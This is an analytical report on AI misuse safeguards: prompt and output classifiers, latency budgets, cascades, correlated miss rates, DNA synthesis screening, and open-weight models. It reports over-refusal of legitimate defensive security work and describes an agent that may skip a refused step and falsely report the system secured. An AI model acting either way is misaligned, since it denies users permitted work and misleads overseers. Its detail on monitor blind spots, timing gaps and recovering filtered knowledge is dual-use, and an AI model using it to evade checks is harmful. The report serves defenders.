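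Developers and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale from 0 to 4, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other three factors.

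Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have scored high, but the same result would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. Amazon's finding would also score 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Because the score depends on that comparison, someone other than the developer should run it.

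### What refusals cost defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse to help people who are protecting a system. They used 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from a US competition in which student teams defend live computers against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests.

Refusals were most common for system hardening, which means making a computer harder to attack, at 43.8%. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and zero for analysing logs. Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Users who said they had authorisation were also refused more often, at 21.8% compared with 11.6% for those who did not. Attackers can claim authorisation too, so there may be good reason to distrust the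 claim, but it makes little sense to treat it as evidence of guilt.

These rates are probably too high. An automatic detector counted the refusals, and three of the researchers checked 200 of the responses by hand. The detector found refusals in 50% of them, but the researchers found only 35%, so Campbell and colleagues call their figures upper bounds. The result also depends heavily on the model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about three times as often as Llama 3.3. All three models date from 2024, so the study is good evidence that the problem existed, but not of how often Fable or Astra refuses such work today.

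Current policies are meant to avoid these mistakes. Anthropic's benign category includes malware analysis and defensive configuration, which closely match the two tasks with the highest refusal rates. But a classifier can still mislabel such requests, and the consequences may be worse for an automated defender. A person can reword a refused request or do the job by hand, while an agent may skip the step and report that it has secured the system.

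Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals also favour attackers, who can switch to models without safeguards while defenders in large organisations often can't. That advantage is smaller if the unrestricted models are much weaker, because attackers who switch also lose a good deal of capability.

Linder and colleagues propose ignoring what users say about their purpose and judging the technical content of the request. They give an example in which three leading models refused one request and complied with another, although both asked for the same actions and only the introduction differed. Their method rates a request on five properties:

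- how much of an attack the answer would supply
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would contain
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for it

A cautious developer could allow only low-risk requests with at least a moderate benefit to defenders, and a more permissive one could weigh all five properties. The ratings can separate requests that standard lists of attack techniques put in the same category. For example, setting a program to start automatically is routine on a Windows computer but much less common on some network equipment, where malicious code is also harder to detect.

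This approach should help with system hardening, where the benefit to defenders is high and the risk is usually low. It helps much less with penetration tests, because an authorised test and a real break-in can involve identical commands, and the content of a request can't prove that the user has permission. Linder and colleagues suggest combining their ratings with verified access, which would provide some evidence of permission.

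The ratings were assigned by hand and automatic rating was left for later work, so the method's error rate as a filter is unknown. Experts sometimes disagreed, for example about how much skill a task required. The method also rates each request separately, so it can't replace the review of whole sessions and accounts.

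## How delay and computing cost decide where a check can run

A review of a whole session can catch an attack that a check on one request misses, but it takes longer and uses more computing power. How long a check can take depends mostly on who is waiting for it. A user who has just sent a prompt notices a one-second delay, while a laboratory that orders DNA expects to wait for days.

### How services measure speed

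Time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the answer begin. Time between tokens is the gap before each later token. Throughput is the number of tokens a server produces per second across all its users. A check's latency budget is the most delay it can add before users find the service unacceptably slow.

In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how a filter changes these times. Without a filter, a model with 8 billion parameters running on a single graphics processor (GPU) produced its first token after about 104 milliseconds (ms) and a 1,024-token answer in 19.32 seconds, or about 19 ms per token. Adding a small filter that checks each token before releasing it delayed the first token to about 127 ms and added an average of 2.33 ms per token. The whole answer then took 21.71 seconds, 12% longer.

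Both speeds are far faster than anyone reads, so a person would hardly notice the difference. The delay matters more for an agent. If an agent wrote 50,000 tokens at these speeds, the filter would add nearly two minutes to about 16 minutes of work. A developer can therefore use a slower check between tokens in a chat window than in a coding agent, even though the agent may be able to do more harm.

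These measurements come from a server with one user. Commercial servers handle many users at once, which raises throughput but usually lengthens the gap between tokens, so the figures are only a rough guide to a large public service.

### How much time each point allows

If a prompt check runs before the model starts, all of its running time adds to the time to first token. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that keeps companies' AI agents to their assigned tasks. Its developers wanted at least 90% of checks to finish within 100 ms. Models on OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers couldn't do this consistently because sending requests over the network and waiting for a server took too long, so the developers ran open-weight models on their own machines.

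The time limit affected how many attacks the filter caught. One candidate model took a median of 150 ms and let through 7% of a set of general attacks. The chosen model took 95 ms and let through 15%, but it also blocked slightly fewer harmless requests than the slower model. The fastest candidate took 81 ms but blocked between a third and a half of the harmless requests. Even the chosen model is close to the limit, because 90% of checks must finish within it and half of the model's checks took longer than 95 ms.

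Average times also don't show how slow the slowest checks are. One version of the prompt filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took 53 ms on average, but the slowest 1% of its checks took at least about 326 ms. If an agent sends 100 requests and the slow checks occur at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one check will be that slow.

A filter can also save time by returning its verdict before its explanation. In *Protect* (2025), the median time to a verdict was 65 ms for text and 107 ms for images. The system acts on the verdict immediately and records the explanation when it arrives.

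A filter that checks every token during generation has to finish in roughly the time the model takes to write the next one. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) timed seven versions of a filter called StreamGuard, which took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote a token every 9.8 ms and one with 70 billion every 99.2 ms, so even the slowest version kept up on average.

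If the service doesn't hold text back, the number of extra tokens that reach the user while the filter decides depends on the decision time r and the time between tokens g:

extra tokens = max(0, ⌈r/g⌉ − 1)

The brackets mean rounding up. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a filter that takes 9.5 ms lets through no extra tokens, and one that takes 36 ms lets through three.

This formula covers a single decision. If the slower filter judged every token separately, it would fall further behind with each one. By the time the filter had judged 100 tokens, the model would have written about 367. A slow filter therefore has to judge tokens in batches.

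DNA suppliers have far more time to run a check. Twist Bioscience, for example, has two to four business days for gene fragment orders. Screening software that processes thousands of DNA letters per second needs at most a few seconds for a gene of 3,000 letters.

Staff time is a tighter limit. A supplier that receives 1,000 orders a day and has to review 5% of them, at half an hour each, would need 25 hours of review a day, or just over three full-time jobs. With only two reviewers, the backlog would grow every day, even if customers accepted long delays.

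Reviewing an answer after delivery doesn't make the user wait. Speed still matters because the user can act on the answer before the review is finished, as in the three-hour takeover of a victim's cloud systems described earlier.

### Four ways to fit a check into the budget

A developer whose check is too slow to run before every token can use it in one of four ways. All four let through harmful content that the classifier misjudges, and most also let some through because of when the check runs.

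| Arrangement | What the user waits for | What can escape because of timing |
|---|---|---|
| Run the check alongside the model | Any part of the check that outlasts the time to first token | Nothing if the service holds the first token until the verdict, otherwise the start of the answer |
| Hold back part of the stream | The first chunk of text and its check | Earlier chunks that looked harmless until a later one revealed their purpose |
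| Pause when a cheap check fires | The second check, in flagged cases only | Text sent before the alert |
| Deliver first and review later | Nothing | The whole answer, or everything an agent does before the review ends |

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a parallel check on the prompt, in which the service sends the prompt to the model and the filter at the same time. If the first token has to wait for the verdict, the added delay is

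delay = max(0, check time − time to first token)

When a filter runs alongside a model that takes 104 ms to produce its first token, a 95 ms check adds no delay and a 170 ms check adds 66 ms. The filter has more time if the model reasons before it answers. The model wastes some computation on requests that the filter then blocks, but there should be few of those.

By default, Amazon's cloud service buffers one or more chunks of a streamed answer and scans them before sending them on, which adds some delay (AWS, *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, 2026).

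Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, estimated how much delay this kind of buffering adds. Their filter checks the answer one sentence at a time while the model writes the next sentence. They replayed recorded answers at different speeds, using an average of 160 tokens in 16 chunks and 36 ms per check. If the model stopped and waited for each check, the delay would be 16 × 36 = 576 ms. When the checks overlap with writing, a simple estimate is

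delay = r + (n − 1) × max(0, r − c)

where r is the time per check, n is the number of chunks and c is the time the model takes to write one chunk. At 160 tokens per second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 ms, so every check except the last is hidden behind the writing and the delay is 36 ms. At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes only 31 ms and the formula gives 107 ms, close to the 102.5 ms that Yu and colleagues report.

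The 36 ms is the delay at the end of the answer. The delay at the start can be much longer, because the user sees nothing until the model has written the first chunk and the filter has checked it. At 20 tokens per second, that takes 536 ms, compared with 50 ms to write a single token. Longer sentences would lengthen this delay.

Frequent checks also give a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. Yu and colleagues' filter flagged an average of 7.41% of harmless answers at some point, while Anthropic's final probe system refused 0.05% of real traffic. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because safety test sets contain many more borderline cases than ordinary traffic. But a developer would need a rate well below 7.41% in practice.

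A streaming filter may let more harm through by misclassifying it than by catching it late. Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful answers. The largest version flagged 92.6% of them by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Running the same classifier faster would not catch the missed 4.9%.

StreamGuard can flag an answer before the harmful words appear, partly because it predicts where the answer is heading. To train it, the researchers had four models continue unfinished answers in several ways, and a safety model scored the results. StreamGuard learned to estimate the average score from the unfinished text. The early warning gives a slower second check time to run.

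Most users never wait for the second check in OpenAI's pausing system for Astra. But if the probes miss a harmful answer, it gets that check only if OpenAI's other system, which covers all conversations, flags it.

Some services let customers deliver the text first and check it afterwards. AWS offers this as an optional asynchronous mode. Microsoft announced a similar filter for its Azure OpenAI Service, at first only for customers it had approved to modify their filters, and warned them that faster delivery could reduce real-time vetting. If a model writes 100 tokens per second and the check takes two seconds, the user receives about 200 tokens before the check finishes, which is enough for a short set of instructions.

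Delivering output before checking it is riskier with an agent, because the filter can't undo an action. If an agent acts every five seconds and a monitor needs 30 seconds to recognise a problem, the agent will take about six more actions before the monitor can stop it. OpenAI accepts this kind of risk in its misalignment monitoring of Astra.

### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, the average computing cost per exchange is

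C = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, which runs on everything, c₂ is the cost of the second check, and f is the share of traffic that the first check escalates. When Cunningham and colleagues used this formula in 2025, they counted only harmless traffic in f, because harmful requests are too rare to affect the total.

If the second check costs 1 unit, the cost of Anthropic's cascade of two text classifiers, described earlier, is

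C = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first check's share is 0.333/0.433, which matches the 77% that Cunningham and colleagues report.

An activation probe makes the first check almost free. By the operation counts in their Gemma example, a probe costs about 0.00005 units if a small separate model costs 1. With 5.5% of traffic escalated,

C = 0.00005 + 0.055 × 1 ≈ 0.055

This is 7.9 times less than 0.433, and the researchers report a reduction of roughly eight times.

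The probe also changes how much computing a lower threshold adds. In the cascade of text classifiers, doubling the escalated share from 10% to 20% raises total computing by only 23%, because the first check accounts for most of it. With a probe, the same increase doubles the total. Even so, the probe could escalate about 43% of traffic before the system used as much computing as the older cascade. A developer worried about missed attacks therefore has plenty of room to lower the probe's threshold, provided that users will accept more second checks.

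The formula is less accurate for Anthropic's move from its original exchange classifier to its text cascade. It predicts that the cascade uses 2.3 times less computing than running the second check on everything, but Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a reduction of only about 1.8 times once the newer second-stage classifier is counted. Rounding may explain some of the gap. The formula also assumes that every exchange takes the same amount of computing, so it underestimates the total if suspicious exchanges are longer than average.

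Input length can also lower a developer's computing costs. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also describe a cascade that passes 8% of inputs to a Gemini model. If all inputs cost the same to check, the cascade would cost about a twelfth as much as using the model on everything, rather than the fiftieth mentioned earlier. The two figures may describe different settings, or the inputs passed on may be much shorter than average. A developer that estimates its computing needs only from the number of escalated prompts could therefore be much too high or too low.

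### How long users wait when the answer pauses

If every escalated exchange pauses once, the average delay is f × T, where T is the length of the second check. OpenAI's system card gives neither the length nor the frequency of Astra's pauses, so this example assumes a one-second check and borrows Anthropic's escalation rate of 5.5%:

average delay = 0.055 × 1,000 ms = 55 ms

In this example, 55 ms is the average delay, but 94.5% of exchanges have no pause and the other 5.5% pause for a full second. The worst delay is longer if the probe can fire repeatedly, so an answer that sets it off three times would pause for three seconds in total.

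Common measures of delay can miss these pauses. *Persona Guardrail* sets a time limit that applies to 90% of checks. Measured that way, the delay here would be zero, although about one exchange in 18 stops for a second. If pauses occurred at random, a user would have a 68% chance of at least one pause over 20 exchanges.

Pauses would cluster among biologists and security researchers, as other false alarms do. If the probe fired on half of a virologist's exchanges, her average delay would be 500 ms, about nine times the overall average. A developer should therefore measure delay separately for these groups, because the average over all users could be low even if these groups waited much longer.

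### Why a cheap check can be slow

Computing cost is the amount of work a check requires, and delay is the time a user waits for it. A larger model usually needs more of both, but a small one can still add delay out of proportion to its size. Wei and colleagues' filter has only about 16 million parameters, 0.2% as many as the model it checks, yet it made answers take 12% longer. Each token is held until the filter finishes, and even a small calculation takes time to start on a GPU, which probably explains much of the difference.

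A check can use a lot of computing without adding delay. Anthropic's 2025 comparison of prompt checks included stand-alone classifiers smaller than the main model, the largest of which needed about 25% as much computing as that model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such classifiers don't have to delay the first token, because they are smaller and can run at the same time as the main model. Another method added a short question to the end of the prompt and applied a probe to the main model's activations there. It needed about 3% as much computing as the main model, but it could delay the answer because the main model had to process the extra text.

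The order of work can change the delay without changing the amount of computing. Yu and colleagues compared two ways to filter an answer sentence by sentence. Both make 16 calls to the filter per answer, so they need about the same computing, but one adds 576 ms and the other adds 36 ms.

Stopping a harmful answer early saves some computing. Yu and colleagues' filter saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer, depending on the test set. This would hardly reduce a public service's computing bill, because harmful answers are rare and the filter also has to check all the harmless ones.

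Cost and delay are connected when checks have to queue for a server. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time to get a verdict is

T / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time that the server is busy. A one-second check takes an average of two seconds if the server is busy half the time, and ten seconds if it is busy 90% of the time. A developer can shorten the queue by paying for spare servers, or it can reduce the number of second checks by raising the first threshold, which lets more harm through. A sudden rise in suspicious traffic, such as an automated attack on the filters, could lengthen the pauses for everyone else whose requests need a second check.

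### What developers do not publish

Anthropic has published mostly relative costs. Cunningham and colleagues withheld details of the largest model in their 2025 study for commercial reasons, so some of the costs they gave were illustrative. The later figures for the probe system cover computing, refusals and the share of traffic escalated. They don't include the delay the checks add for a user in milliseconds, or how long the slowest 1% of checks take.

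OpenAI does not say how much computing its misalignment monitoring for Astra uses, but it reports that part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours. That figure excludes the models that carried out the attacks. OpenAI runs this kind of testing mainly when it prepares or updates a model, while monitoring runs every time Astra uses a tool for a customer.

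Outsiders can't tell why a developer screens some uses more heavily than others unless they know the running costs and delays. For example, OpenAI applies its stream-pausing system only to higher-risk uses. It may consider the system unnecessary elsewhere, or it may have decided that wider use would require too much computing and cause too many interruptions.

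## How the checks combine, and what is left when one is missing

Someone trying to use biology to hurt people may have to get past several checks run by different companies. How well the checks work together depends on how often they miss the same attempts.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt filter misses 20% of harmful attempts, a check on the answer misses 10% and a DNA supplier misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them miss the same attempt is the product of their miss rates:

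P(all miss) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Here that is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this formula to justify defence in depth, the practice of placing several safeguards one behind another. Each added safeguard shrinks the product further. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail together only once in 10 billion cases. That would take ten independent techniques.

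Independence means that an attempt that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Now suppose that none of the three checks can recognise a certain 4% of harmful attempts, that their errors on the other 96% are independent, and that each check's overall miss rate is the same as before. The chance that all three miss becomes

0.04 + 0.96 × (0.16/0.96) × (0.06/0.96) × (0.26/0.96) ≈ 0.043

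The result is 4.3%, about seven times the first answer. A fourth check with the same blind spot could not bring it below 4%, even if it caught every other attempt. A check that caught only half of all attempts, including half of those in the blind spot, would cut it to about 2.1%.

For two checks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

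The correlation ρ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks always miss the same attempts.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how checks on AI agents' actions combine, using 560 actions that the checks should have stopped. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. Adding the second judge still halved the misses. A judge combined with a fixed list of text-matching rules came much closer to independence. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the two together missed 1.3%.

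Yang also added rules for cloud services to the list. These reduced what the list alone missed by at least a fifth, but caught nothing that three judges together had let through. So if a developer reports only how much one check has improved, the whole system may be no safer.

Nobody was trying to defeat the checks in Yang's test, but a real attacker would look for attempts that all of them miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, older open models, using attacks that adapted to each safeguard. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests. But the overlap between any two safeguards was not clearly greater than the overlap between two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model. Much of it arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard.

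### Where shared blind spots come from

Classifiers trained on the same examples can miss the same cases. Anthropic's activation probe and text classifier were trained on much the same data, but the cases they missed overlapped less than those missed by two text classifiers, because the probe and the text classifier take different inputs.

According to Chan and colleagues, DNA screening software looks for similarity to known hazards instead of dangerous function, which is why it has trouble with AI-redesigned proteins, orders divided among suppliers, and reference databases crowded with relatives of pathogens. A second supplier with a different similarity-search program would therefore add less protection than its separate miss rate suggests.

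OpenAI trained Astra's biological refusals and classifiers separately to reduce this kind of overlap, or "to decorrelate our safeguards". This removes one source of shared errors, but others may remain. The same company decides which threats both should cover, so both could miss a danger that its scenarios leave out.

A test of a newer model shows why the separation is useful. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI agent is asked to help get orders past DNA screening. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, earlier test versions had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. With the production safeguards on, every version still blocked all requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused every request without the classifiers, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

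If SecureBio had tested only the complete system, it would have found nothing wrong. But the failure would have mattered if a user got past the classifiers or had verified access with the classifiers switched off. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both separately and together, because a separate test can locate a weak component and a combined test can reveal problems that appear only when components interact.

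The same benchmark shows that a model's safeguards and a supplier's screening aren't fully independent, even though different companies run them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on it. An attacker who gets past a model's filters may therefore have better odds of getting past the supplier's screening. The benchmark runs on computers, so it doesn't show that anyone could turn the result into working DNA.

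### One vaccine laboratory at all four points

Suppose a small company is developing a vaccine against a respiratory virus. One of its scientists asks a model which changes would make a surface protein of the virus more stable. She then asks why an experiment with the virus failed, and later orders DNA that codes for the altered protein.

The prompt filter has her question, attached files and account history, but it doesn't have the answer and can't confirm that she works on vaccines unless the developer has verified her. Claude Fable would probably send both questions to Opus 5, because virology is one of the subjects it reroutes. Astra itself might refuse to answer. With the filters off, it wrongly refused 2.2% of the harmless biology prompts in OpenAI's tests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

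During generation, the classifiers can also check the answer so far. The explanation of protein stability might well pass. OpenAI lists help with a failed respiratory virus experiment as an example of the dual-use assistance it restricts, so that answer could stop partway if the company asking has no verified access.

If the company then redesigns the protein with an open tool on its own computer, nobody screens that step.

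The DNA supplier receives the exact sequence, the company's name and a delivery address. The sequence most closely matches a known pathogen, so a person reviews the order. The reviewer has no record of the conversation that explains the design, and may not be able to tell a stabilising change from a dangerous one. A well-known institute can point to years of publications, but a new company may have none and could wait while the reviewer writes to its biosafety officer.

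Deployment monitoring covers weeks of the scientist's activity. It counts in her favour that her requests, taken together, look like a vaccine project. But if she rephrased her blocked question ten times, she would look much like someone searching for a jailbreak. The developer could move her account to a stricter setting without learning that a supplier had examined her project and approved her DNA order.

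Each check adds another chance of a mistake. If each of the four points wrongly stopped 5% of legitimate projects like hers, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one stop would be

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

Correlated errors would lower this total but concentrate the stops on the same laboratories. Real systems can do worse than the arithmetic predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards one at a time and estimated that all seven together would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the assembled system refused 83%.

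Some of these stops would be avoidable if the points shared information, with the customer's consent:

- The developer could confirm to the supplier that it has verified the laboratory and approved its research plan.
- The design tool could attach a signed record of how the protein was made, as in NTI's proposed metadata exchange.
- The supplier could tell the developer that it had reviewed and approved an order, or that it had refused one.

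The last of these would be the most useful against an attacker, because a refused order and a series of blocked questions together are much stronger evidence than either alone. It is also the most sensitive, since it would give an AI company information about a customer's unpublished research.

Sharing a credential can also make several checks fail at once. If the developer, the design tool and the supplier all relax their checks for the same credential, an attacker who steals it gets past all of them. To avoid this, the supplier can use the credential to confirm who the customer is but still screen the sequence as strictly as before.

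### The four points compared

| | Prompt intake | Generation | Synthesis ordering | Deployment monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data seen | Request, earlier conversation, account | The same, plus the answer so far and the model's activations | Exact sequence, customer's identity and address | Stored exchanges from one or more accounts |
| Main blind spots | The answer, a disguised purpose | Text not yet written, harm spread over several sessions | Conversations with AI, orders from other suppliers, unfamiliar designs | Work done elsewhere, deleted records |
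| Time available | A fraction of a second | Milliseconds per token, or a short pause | Days | Hours to weeks |
| Who is covered | Users of services that run filters | Users of services that run filters | Customers of suppliers that screen, with or without AI | Users of services that keep or analyse records |
| Can it still prevent harm? | Yes, before the model gives any help | Yes, by withholding the rest of the answer | Yes, before the DNA ships, but not in cyber misuse | Only later steps |

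### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the checks on prompts and generated answers, and the developer has no traffic to monitor. A company that hosts such a model can add filters, but a user can avoid them by running a private copy. The developer can't withdraw the model either, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

The DNA supplier receives the same order whichever model helped to design it, so synthesis screening still applies, though the requirement to screen is limited (the new US policy, NSTM-6, covers only buyers with federal life-science funding). Cyber misuse has no equivalent supplier, so protection depends mostly on the target's own defences.

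How much this matters depends on what open models can do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and the previous November's Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks against whole networks. The open models' own safeguards hardly impeded the tests. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

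Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which the company planned to release openly by late July, did better still. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) On average it reached step 17, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards did not block the attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result suggests a danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to banks.

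Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, where Astra later got full marks, though OpenAI scored its test slightly differently. Kimi K3 didn't reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in about 20. For the hardest attacks, filters on closed models still withhold help that attackers can't get from a model they download. This may last only months, but defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws.

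There is less evidence on open models in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. Across a broad set of benchmarks, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models in spring 2026. If the lag is similar in biology, open models would now be roughly where closed models were this spring, about a year after Anthropic began screening Claude Opus 4 for weapons questions. This estimate is rough because a model can lag by different amounts in different subjects.

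An older test was more reassuring. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes training the company's open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company rated below its High threshold for biological risk. Open models have improved a great deal since then.

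Biological design tools often have no closed version for open ones to catch up with. Chan and colleagues cite a detailed assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. NTI reports that the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool about ten times faster than its predecessor, as open-source software in December 2025. But it also reports that biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations, one of the abilities that would worry biosecurity experts most.

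### Removing dangerous training data

Leaving dangerous material out of an open model's training data is a partial substitute for filters, because the resulting gap in the model's knowledge is built into the files users download and they can't switch it off. Developers use keyword searches and classifiers to find the documents or sequences to remove.

A user can train the model on the missing data, though, as the $80 retraining of the filtered ESM-2 protein models showed. Chan and colleagues describe a similar result for Evo 2, an open DNA model whose developers excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Other researchers trained it further on such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity.

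Scale AI, Princeton University and their partners found that harmful knowledge can persist in the internal layers of biological models after data filtering, and that common techniques can recover it, according to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Developers have also tried altering a model's files to make retraining harder, a method called weight locking. Chan and colleagues report that informed attackers still recovered some of the restricted abilities, and they treat weight locking as a supplement to other safeguards.

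Filtering a chatbot's training data raises further problems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may work out dangerous facts by combining harmless ones, and that a user can supply the missing material in the prompt. Removing everything relevant would also make the model much less useful to the vaccine laboratory, because the model needs pathogen research to help with vaccines.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents could also weaken the protection filtering gives against novices by taking over the technical work of retraining.

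### Which safeguard should come first

The Institute for Progress comes closest to putting synthesis screening first, because it sees synthetic DNA as the best place for controls. Open models strengthen its case, since a DNA supplier's check also covers people who use an unfiltered model or no AI at all. But the institute doesn't propose screening DNA instead of AI models.

A supplier also has little evidence of what a customer intends. Edward You represented the FBI in the work on the first US screening guidance, in 2010. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that the group asked what people were ordering and why, but did much less work on intent. An AI developer may have weeks of conversations that bear on a user's intent.

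OpenAI puts model safeguards first against cyber misuse, which involves no DNA order to screen. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that its checks might interrupt even work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity.

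In biology, Chan and colleagues call control over who can use a model the most consequential layer, because monitoring, output screening and the power to withdraw access all depend on it. They still want DNA screening, as do the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed the letter calling for compulsory checks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, also covers general-purpose models, biological data, design tools and DNA synthesis in its chapter on prevention.

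So the dispute is mostly about where the next improvement would do the most good. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let o be the share of attackers who use a model without filters, m the share of attempts that the filters miss on other models, and s the chance that an attacker obtains the DNA. If these are independent, and every attacker needs both a model's help and the DNA, the chance of getting both is

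P = (o + (1 − o)m) × s

If a developer halves its filters' miss rate from 10% to 5%, P falls by about 24% when 10% of attackers use unfiltered models, but by only about 1% when 80% do. Halving s halves P in both cases. For an attack that needs no DNA order, s is 1, so better synthesis screening does not reduce P.

On these assumptions, the more attackers turn to open models, the stronger the case for spending on DNA screening in biology and on the targets' own defences in cyber. Nobody knows the value of o, because no developer receives requests from the people it counts.
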